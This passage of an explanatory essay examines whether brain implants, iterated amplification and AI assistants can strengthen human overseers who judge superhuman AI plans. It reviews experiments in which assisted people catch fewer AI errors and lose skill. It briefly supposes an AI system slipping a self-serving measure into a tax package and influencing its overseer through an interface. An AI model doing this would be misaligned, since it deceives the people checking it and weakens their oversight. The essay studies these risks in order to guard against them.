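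*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* similarly concludes that the ratio is still far too high to scale electrodes up to the whole brain. The workshop's 16 specialists considered light and ultrasound as gentler alternatives. Light scatters in tissue, so it can't reach far. Ultrasound goes deeper but normally can't resolve anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre, and a cube of human cortex that size contains roughly 30 neurons.

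Better hardware would not solve what Benson-Tilsen calls the fundamental problem, which is that nobody knows how to write a program whose output would be useful to neurons engaged in creative or philosophical thought. Engineers know what a device for a paralysed hand should achieve, but they have no such target for an economist trying to work out whether a reform is sound. If programmers could compute something that would help her, such as a list of the most dangerous interactions, they could display it on a screen. An implant would be uniquely useful only for help that can't be put into words or pictures, and nobody knows how to compute that kind of help.

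Engineers might not need to know. *Brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 article, argues that practical devices succeed without a complete understanding of the brain because the user and the decoder adapt to each other. T18's progress fits that description. Perhaps an economist and an implanted program could learn to exchange useful signals in the same way. But T18 could see after every attempt whether he had typed the right letter. The economist might wait ten years to learn whether she was right about a reform, and if it had been ruinous, she would find out too late to prevent the harm. Developers could train her and the device on old plans with known flaws, but nobody could be sure that their skill would carry over to plans beyond human understanding.

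Benson-Tilsen prefers connecting brains to each other, since neurons can already work with other neurons. If two economists, one an expert on credit and the other on wages, had linked brains, each might sense the other's doubts before either could put them into words. He thinks this could need a hundred times fewer connections than linking areas within one brain, which would make it worth trying soon, though he admits it might not qualitatively improve difficult thinking. A third version would connect a person to neurons grown in a dish, but laboratories would have to grow tissue that can do useful thinking.

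### Writing knowledge into a brain

The most appealing possibility for the economist is that a device could give her the concepts she lacks. Delivering them would not require much capacity. At 10 bits a second, a student could take in about 9 megabytes in a year of full-time study (2,000 hours), the size of a few photographs.

The student, however, doesn't store a copy of the course. Neuroscientists generally think that learning changes the strengths of connections between neurons, and which connections change depends on what the student already knows. The human brain has about 100 trillion of them. Stimulating electrodes make neurons fire and may indirectly strengthen some connections, but no one can use them to set particular connections to chosen strengths. Nor does anyone know which strengths would amount to understanding an unfamiliar idea in economics.

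Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills. If engineers copied a pianist's brain activity into someone else, the pattern would not fit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. He thinks stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts, which don't depend on muscles in the same way. But an economic concept depends on other concepts, so a copied one may not fit the concepts already in the recipient's brain.

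Experiments on memory provide the best evidence that writing signals into the brain can improve a mental ability. In 2018 researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California tested a device on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories. They recorded how neurons fired when patients answered correctly in a picture-memory task, and built a model of how one part of each patient's hippocampus drove another. When they stimulated the cells in the pattern the model predicted, the patients' short-term memory for pictures improved by about a third.

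This result weakens Benson-Tilsen's objection slightly, because the device did supply a useful computation. But the researchers found that computation by copying what the patient's own brain did when it succeeded. That method can make good performance more frequent, but it can't enable a brain to do something it has never done. The experiment was also small, and its participants had a disease that often impairs memory. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients made their memory worse. In a 2018 study of 25 patients, stimulating a different area when the brain seemed likely to forget raised recall by about 15 per cent. Even a reliable memory improvement would help the economist only with details she could otherwise look up, unless it also let her keep more of them in mind while she reasoned.

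A Yale study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026 has attracted attention as evidence that interfaces can speed up learning in healthy people. *Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback* (Busch, Fincke and colleagues, 2024), an early report of the study, describes the method. Twenty people lay in an fMRI scanner and first used a joystick to steer a character through a virtual arena. The researchers analysed activity in brain regions involved in navigation and found the small set of patterns along which that activity naturally varied, called the neural manifold.

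In later sessions the participants could steer only with their brain activity. A computer analysed a new scan every two seconds and turned the character accordingly. At first their brain activity contributed only 20 per cent of the control, and this share rose or fell with their success. The steering depended on the strongest natural pattern in one session, a weaker natural pattern in another, and a pattern that their brains hardly produced in a third. They learned to steer with both natural patterns but made no significant progress with the unnatural one.

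Dalton (2026), in *Scientists Let People Play Video Games Using Only Their Thoughts*, reports that participants learned to operate the interface in less than an hour with a natural pattern. Earlier fMRI systems had needed as many as ten sessions, and about a third of users never gained control. However, Busch and colleagues didn't test whether participants remembered more or reasoned better afterwards. *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* (Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti, 2025) has the same limitation. In that study, 15 healthy people trained for five days to control a two-choice device by imagining syllables. The group improved, though individuals varied widely.

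The Yale result may still matter to an overseer, because it suggests that people quickly learn only mental activity close to what their brains already do. If the same is true of ideas, a device could help the economist with concepts near the ones she has but would fail with the AI system's strangest quantities. That is a large extrapolation from steering a character in a game. Longer training may also overcome the limit, since in 2019 Oby and colleagues found that it let monkeys learn new patterns of neural activity. But if the economist needed months of gradual training with an implant, she would be in much the same position as if she were taking a course.

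### What merging would mean

The companies' ambitions go beyond what their trials have tested. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding, partly from OpenAI. It wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and says this will require devices that exchange far more information with the brain and are much less invasive. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals by ultrasound. The company presented these as research goals, without results from human trials.

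niplav could find no clear explanation of what merging would consist of, and argues that most proposals come down to faster interaction between a person and a computer. For an overseer, the best reply is that an interface fast enough might let her follow an AI system's thinking as it happened and stop it when she noticed something wrong. She would then be judging the reasoning as it developed, which might be easier than judging a finished package of 400 measures.

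The information rates make this difficult. If the system wrote out its reasoning at 100 words a second, it would produce about 500 bits a second, more than ten times what a reader can take in, by Zheng and Meister's figures. With hundreds of copies running at once, the overseer could read almost none of their reasoning. She would have to rely on something to select the important passages, and a second AI system could do that and show them on an ordinary screen.

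niplav also describes an arrangement in which developers identify the component of an AI system most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and replace it with a human connected to the system. The economist would set the direction of policy for the next ten years, and the system would work out the measures for each month. This would change the evaluation problem, because the long-term plan would be her own. But the plan would be only as good as she could make it, so a government that wanted a better one than its economists could devise would not get it. The interface would also help only if the system needed her decisions at a certain rate. She couldn't make thousands a second, and if the system needed only one a day, she could type it.

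A more radical idea is merging, in which the results of the AI system's reasoning would enter the economist's mind as her own thoughts. She might grasp the effect of measure 12 on measure 340 as directly as she sees that two and two make four. This would go well beyond faster interaction, but it would need write access and useful computation that nobody has. It would also give an AI system a direct way to influence the person who is supposed to check it.

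Participants in the 2023 workshop expected the neurotechnologies most helpful to alignment to take the longest to develop, and feared that some would arrive after AGI. Their rankings came from a two-hour meeting, so they are weak forecasts, but the pattern fits the evidence on implants. If merging with AI in the near future means interacting with it faster, though, a government can learn a good deal about the benefits without operating on anyone, by comparing how well its economist judges plans with and without an AI system she uses through a keyboard.

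## Does working with AI make a human overseer stronger or weaker?

Millions of people already do part of their thinking with an AI system, so this form of augmentation is much easier to study than implants or edited genes. On average, people with an AI assistant judge better than people without one. In the newest experiments, however, they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the overseer's job. There are also signs that people who rely on an assistant for months lose skills, and that beginners who rely on one never acquire them.

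### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed an ambitious use of AI assistants, a training scheme called iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as setting economic policy. A government can see whether a policy worked by watching the economy for several years, but it is hard to train an AI system on feedback that slow. Developers hope to get good judgements sooner from an ordinary person working with assistants.

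Suppose the economist starts with an assistant that answers at random. She answers some simple questions about taxes and wages by herself, and developers train the assistant to predict her answers. She then gets harder questions and several copies of the trained assistant. She splits each question into smaller ones, gives those to the copies, and combines their replies into an answer that neither she nor a single copy could have produced alone. The developers train the assistant on these combined answers, which improves every copy, and she moves on to even harder questions.

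The overseer would never have time to produce all the training examples, so a second model learns from records of how she splits questions and combines replies, and does most of that work for her. If all goes well, the final assistant approximates a very large team of copies of her. If every question is split into ten subquestions, six levels deep, each answer would take the place of more than a million small judgements like hers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the overseer and her assistants also inspect the model whenever training changes it.

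The scheme's first condition is that a person with several assistants does better than one assistant alone. The improvement can be small and the teamwork inefficient, since ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one would still give the developers something to train on. Christiano and colleagues think this condition is likely to hold because organisations of people often outperform individuals, and copies of an assistant have no office politics.

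Their example is a choice between two designs for a transit system. The person would ask about costs, usefulness and risks, and each of those questions would split into smaller ones, such as how long construction might be delayed or what particular groups of passengers need. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much disruption a faster train is worth, and the assistant is supposed to learn those as well. The tax package would split in the same way up to a point, since copies of the assistant could examine its 79,800 pairs of measures. But if one step of the argument requires someone to hold thirty interacting quantities in mind at once, the economist may not be able to break that step into smaller questions.

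The replies must also be reliable, or the economist must notice when they aren't. If an answer depends on ten replies and each is right 99 per cent of the time, all ten will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If each of those replies depended on ten others of the same quality, the figure would fall to 37 per cent. Errors built up slightly from level to level in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The developers must train the assistant on the kinds of subquestion the economist will ask, which they may not know in advance.

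Training also has to preserve what made the economist's answers good. The trained assistant answers in one go, without splitting the question into subquestions as she did, so it may reach its conclusions by shortcuts of its own. An auditor could read her subquestions in the training records, but they might not explain how the assistant judged a new reform.

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five small computing puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It solved them almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved puzzles. But a hand-written program played the part of the person. As the researchers acknowledged, the experiments therefore showed that the training loop can be stable, but not whether people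 can split up real policy questions. Eight years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight protocol in production.

### Does the team beat the assistant?

Other researchers have tested the first condition with real people, though mostly in a simpler form, with one person and one assistant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result. (This is a different Bowman from the author of the knapsack study.) Participants answered multiple-choice questions with access to a chat assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a short story of some 5,000 words, which participants could not finish reading within the five-minute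 limit.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Majority vote of people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants found ways to get more out of the assistant than they got by asking it directly. Some asked for definitions and facts before mentioning the question, and some tested each possible answer in a new conversation to check whether the assistant's responses were consistent. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

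Only ten people took part, and the researchers excluded two, one on each kind of question, who had done far better than the rest without help and had beaten the assistant's best score. The study therefore can't show whether an assistant helps someone who is already very good, as a government's chosen overseer should be. Working with the assistant also made participants overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, more than their accuracy did, and when the group's combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. An overseer who approved every answer she was certain about would have approved many wrong ones.

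Larger surveys of the evidence are less favourable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, about three times the average gain from methylphenidate in the drug trials, though on different tasks. But the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an overseer does when approving or rejecting a plan.

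How well people and AI did together, compared with the better of the two alone, depended strongly on which was better. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The AI was also 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people managed only 55 per cent, and together they scored 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule advice about it.

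This is a problem for iterated amplification, because after a few rounds the economist would be weaker than her assistants on most subjects and would still have to improve on them. But the experiments are only indirect evidence against it. In almost all of them, the AI gave a complete answer and the person decided whether to accept it, whereas in Christiano's scheme the person divides up the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

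People may also have had too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues reexamined the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 questions, and participants never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair did 0.30 better, though that estimate rests on few results and the true difference could be zero.

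Nobody deliberately varied the feedback in these experiments, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Bowman and colleagues revealed the right answer after every question, yet their participants' accuracy barely rose between the first and second halves of the work. Even if feedback is the remedy, it suits people identifying birds better than economists, who may wait ten years to find out whether a reform was sound.

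### Which mistakes people still catch

An overseer's average score can hide whether they catch the AI's errors, which is what matters most to a government. An overseer who copied every verdict of an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time would score 90 per cent and never catch an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error detection, which means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them, from synergy, where the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. To measure error detection, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong.

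Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes AI help for human reviewers among its safety methods, and warns that a reviewer who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by another team at the company, in which online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right about 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences, and individual workers about 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right about only 60.5 per cent, while a majority vote of the workers was right about 71.3 per cent. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

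The researchers then divided new workers into ten groups. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict were about 86 per cent accurate when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Workers who saw two versions of the output arguing for opposite conclusions did no better than those who worked alone. Only a list of search results and quotations with no conclusion attached clearly raised accuracy. It helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With that help, and a majority vote on the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

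The advantage disappeared once the workers had practised the task. When the same pool was tested again, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with a confidence score now made people less accurate. An assistant that helps a new overseer could therefore hinder the same person a few months later.

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. On the questions where the AI was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 per cent, mainly because they adopted the AI's answer when it was right.

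*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deception, biased answers and unsafe actions by AI agents. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. One form of AI help showed people three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order. In the other, Gemini broke the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

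The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people who worked alone.

| Study | What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations only | +8 | +2.5 (could be chance) |
| Jain and colleagues | Quotations, reasoning and verdict | about +15 | significantly worse |
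| Xu and colleagues | Two likely answers with explanations | +17 | +5 (could be chance) |
| Shi and colleagues | Three candidate answers | +7 | −16 |
| Shi and colleagues | Question split into parts, most of them filled in | +12 | −14 |

In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups of three people corrected the AI on about 37 per cent of the questions it got wrong, but only 21 per cent when they were shown three candidate answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop. When the AI's favourite was wrong but the right answer was among the three candidates, people seldom picked the right one. On a test about AI systems that lie, only 11 per cent of those who chose a candidate in this situation chose the right one.

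One of their tasks comes close to measuring a detection rate. People read detailed plans for AI agents and judged which were unsafe. Unaided groups recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans, groups given three candidate answers 81.2 per cent, and groups given the divided questions 84.9 per cent. If these rates held for the overseer described earlier, who receives one ruinous plan a month, her chance of having stopped every one would fall below half in the seventh month if she worked alone, and in the fourth if she had the candidate answers. With the candidate answers she would also approve more of the safe plans, so her government might well be pleased with the assistant even though she missed more of the ruinous ones.

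Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups under different conditions, so the help itself may not have caused the differences. The two kinds of help also used different models, so the results don't show which method was worse. Most importantly, the participants were online workers, and an economist reading about economics may be harder to sway. But according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer works in a new language.

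The study also shows why a human overseer is worth protecting. People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5 and 65.3 per cent, but they often went wrong on different questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's, so an unassisted person added more than a second AI model did. Combining human and AI answers to make better decisions has proved difficult. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of using confidence scores to choose between the two answers, which on average did 0.3 points worse than relying on the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate overall.

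These studies also offer the closest thing to a test of iterated amplification with real people. Splitting questions into parts helped Xu and colleagues' participants on tasks made of separate pieces, by 10 points on web research and 25 on reading a long text, but it didn't help them detect deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI split each conversation by subject, so it asked sensible questions about what the speakers were discussing but none about whether one of them was lying. Similarly, the economist could receive 400 accurate replies about rates and thresholds and still miss a measure in the tax package that served the AI system's purposes instead of the government's.

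In Shi and colleagues' version, people working on the divided questions were right 64.5 per cent of the time, about a point better than Gemini alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Christiano's scheme could work with small gains, but only if they are real. The people in this experiment also did little of the dividing or answering. On one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the parts before anyone saw them.

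### What months of assistance do to skill

An AI assistant may change what an overseer can do without it, as well as the verdicts she reaches with it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation weakens the skills of people who operate industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator keeps her skill by practising, but automation takes away that practice, so she is poorly prepared when she has to take over.

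Bainbridge also noticed a problem that applies directly to superhuman plans. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions one by one. She can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and she learned to do that by making such decisions herself. The next generation of operators won't have had that practice.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions and stop now and then to ask permission. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, reasoning and results than anyone can read, so users begin to approve its requests without looking closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Programmers who supervise agents come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code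 is correct once it passes its tests.

They also describe how the damage could spread. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the next version will write smoother summaries that are quicker to skim, making careless approval even easier without anyone intending it. The same could happen to a government that used its economist's signatures as evidence that last year's reforms were good. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no experiments, and nobody has yet measured the whole loop.

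The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without the AI.

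That is a drop of about a fifth within months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. The study was observational, so the drop may have other causes. The clinics were doing many more examinations by then, so the doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have differed too. But Bainbridge would have predicted a result like this, because the AI had taken over the part of the job that involves noticing things.

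Using AI seems to harm learning more reliably than it harms established skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on an exam they took alone. In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about it afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

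Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. This evidence is less convincing, because a brain should be less busy when an AI does part of the task, just as a person with a calculator does less arithmetic. That doesn't mean the person has lost any ability.

Other evidence suggests that working with AI can make people stronger. In 2023 Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After AI systems surpassed the best human players in 2016, the professionals' decisions improved markedly and they made more moves that nobody had played before. They played without assistance, so any gains from studying with AI carried over to their unaided play. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the field, calls whether thinking with AI weakens people's ability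 to think without it the most important open question, with early signs in both directions.

### Outsourcing a thought or gaining a new way to think

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) draws a distinction that helps to explain why the results differ. A user can outsource a thought to a machine by posing a problem and receiving an answer, which leaves her own thinking much as it was. A machine can also give her new elements to think with. The paper's example is a design tool that has learned from a large collection of typefaces and lets its user adjust qualities such as boldness directly. Someone who uses it for long enough may start to see typefaces in terms of those qualities, and can then think with them without the tool.

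The Turkish students who had an ordinary chatbot mostly outsourced the work by asking it for answers. Another group in the same experiment had a chatbot that teachers had instructed to give hints and withhold solutions. This group did even better in practice than the first, and its exam scores were about the same as those of students who had no chatbot. Similarly, the programmers at Anthropic who handed the work to the assistant scored below 40 per cent on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had produced, scored 65 per cent or more. These subgroups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the higher scores may be due to those programmers' curiosity rather than to how they used the assistant.

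Oversight experiments fit the same pattern. Giving a person a verdict with reasons encourages her to adopt it, but giving her only quotations leaves her to judge for herself. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, quotations were the only kind of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. The Go players had the most favourable conditions because they could try a move, see at once how the AI rated it, and continue until they understood why.

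The distinction also clarifies how an assistant might help the economist. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, including limited attention and the difficulty of verifying claims beyond one's own expertise. Outsourcing can ease the limits on attention, since an assistant that sorts the pairs of measures saves the economist months of work. It does much less for verification, because if she can't follow the argument for the package, she probably can't follow the assistant's argument about it. To follow either argument, she would need to gain a concept she lacks.

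It is hard to test whether an AI system can give experts concepts that people have never had, but there is one small success. Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and selected those that did not appear in human games. They showed examples to four grandmasters, all of whom became better at finding the program's moves in similar positions. The study had no comparison group, and the grandmasters were among the best players alive. Still, the economist needs this kind of help with the AI system's unnamed quantities, and it looks much more like a lesson than like an assistant working beside her.

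Nobody has shown that teaching people an AI's concepts carries over from chess to judging plans. Chess has fixed rules and a program that can grade every move, whereas an AI that teaches an economist its concepts also teaches her what to regard as a good reform. She may also then be using the AI's judgement rather than her own. This concern is more serious when she has learned a way of thinking from the AI than when she has only asked it for an answer, because she can't set aside a way of thinking when she wants a second opinion.

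### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to keep overseers capable, and a few already have some experimental support. The simplest of these is to have the overseer write down her own verdict before she sees the assistant's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people, along with designs that made them wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. People were less likely to accept bad advice with these designs than when they saw an answer and an explanation straight away, but they least liked the designs that helped them most.

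This would only partly work for the tax package. The economist can form an opinion of a single measure before she reads the assistant's, but not of the whole reform, which is why she needed help. She could keep the rule for the parts she can judge herself and ask for raw evidence on the rest. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant should present this evidence without a conclusion, and that her government should check every few months whether even that still helps.

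Berger and colleagues favour feedback as the remedy. The economist can't get feedback on new reforms in time, but she could practise on old ones whose outcomes are known. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also track how long each review takes, since an overseer whose reviews get shorter while the plans get longer has probably stopped reading. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that people who know an employer is timing them may learn to leave the document open without reading it.

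One proposal for preventing lost skill is regular work without AI. An economist would occasionally model a small reform without AI, as pilots fly by hand to stay in practice. The proposal follows from Bainbridge, but there seems to be no trial of it with people who oversee AI, and nobody knows how many hours a month would be enough. In the Polish clinics, continuing to do some examinations without AI evidently wasn't enough to maintain doctors' detection rate. They might have kept it if the clinics had set aside some examinations for deliberate practice, with a colleague checking for what the doctor missed.

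The other proposals change the overseer's job rather than the interface. Shifts and enforced breaks limit fatigue. Employers can drop targets that reward quick approval, and they can make sure that the overseer gains nothing if the plan goes ahead. These measures work even when the overseer's judgement is already poor, because they don't depend on her noticing that it is.

None of these practices enables the economist to judge a plan that was beyond her at the start. They preserve the ability she has by slowing her down, which gives everyone around her a reason to object. An official who wants the reform signed this spring will see that she insists on writing out her own opinion first, declines the assistant's summary and spends one day a week on work that a machine could do in a minute.

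## Would a more intelligent overseer judge better and keep the same values?

Suppose one of these routes gives the economist 30 more IQ points. She needs reasoning ability to work out what the 400 measures would do. She needs calibration, meaning confidence that matches her accuracy, to know whether she understands them well enough to sign. She also needs values close to those of the public she acts for, because two economists can agree that a reform will raise wages and empty half the country's villages, and still disagree about whether to approve it. Most augmentation aims only to improve reasoning. The evidence suggests that a more able overseer would reason better even about divisive subjects, but would not reliably know her own weaknesses any better. Whether she kept her values would depend largely on the route.

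If her calibration doesn't keep up with her reasoning, augmentation can lower her detection rate, just as a drug that raised only her confidence would. Suppose augmentation doubles the number of packages she understands, from 30 in 100 to 60, but she believes she understands 80. If 20 of the 100 are flawed, she approves about 4 flawed packages that she wrongly thinks she understands, and her detection rate falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

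### Other people's biases

Most people think they are less prone to bias than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In the first study of *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012), 482 undergraduates read descriptions of several biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and rated how prone they and other people were to each. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, had larger blind spots, but they were generally no less biased when the researchers measured the biases directly.

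The students had reported their own SAT scores, which may be unreliable. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave ability tests to 653 adults in one experiment and 404 in another. In both, abler participants tended to have larger blind spots, but the correlation was 0.20, so ability accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. In the second experiment, the abler participants were less likely to judge a decision by its outcome or to accept a bad argument because its conclusion was believable, and both differences would help an overseer. But ability made no significant difference to self-serving bias, and the abler participants' lower levels of actual bias did not explain their larger blind spots.

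The blind spot may also be partly the result of how the questions were worded. The descriptions told participants that people in general show each bias, so anyone who rated others as biased may have been accepting what the researchers said. The evidence that intelligent people know themselves worse is therefore weak, but there is a better case that intelligence doesn't bring much self-knowledge, at least across the range of ability in these samples. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to become well calibrated somewhere beyond Einstein's level of intelligence, but these results show no trend in that direction.

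### The handgun table

Political loyalty could distort the economist's verdict more directly. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. For some the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* includes a worked example of the same kind:

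| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which participants had to work out for themselves, shows that gun control reduces crime. A hurried reader sees that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without, and concludes the opposite. In half of the versions, the researchers swapped the column labels so that the correct answer suited the other side of the debate.

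People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream question. On the handgun ban question, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. These people seemed to use their skill selectively, to reach the answer their side preferred. If overseers behaved this way, augmenting an economist who disliked high taxes would make her better at finding fault with packages that raised them.

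Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results before their own attempt. They tested 2,355 people from a representative panel on five divisive subjects, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original subject, political loyalty made a difference of 19 percentage points among the less numerate half and about 2 among the more numerate half. Taxation was the only subject on which the results looked like Kahan's, and that pattern could have been due to chance. *COVID-19 and Politically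 Motivated Reasoning* reports that Democrats and Republicans did about equally well in a test of 1,114 people that used tables about the pandemic.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science "hardly settled", but most of the evidence now suggests that ability helps people reason about politics too. But it doesn't make them impartial. In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, people were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side, and this held for numerate people overall. A more intelligent economist would probably catch more flaws in every kind of package, but still fewer in the ones she liked than in the ones she disliked. A government could compensate for that by appointing overseers from opposing parties and letting each of them veto a plan.

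Making the reasoning easier may also reduce the bias. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) used tables about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Instructions for the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. This suggests that people rely on their politics when the arithmetic takes too much effort. An augmentation that made hard steps feel easy might therefore make an overseer fairer as well as cleverer. But a superhuman plan will usually contain some step that is still too hard for her, and she could rely on her politics to judge it.

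### The top one per cent

Extra ability can still help people who already have plenty. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed children who took the SAT at about age 12 and scored in the top 1 per cent for ability. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that even within this group, those with higher scores went on to earn more and gain more education. According to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, gifted students obtain doctorates, publications, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the general rate.

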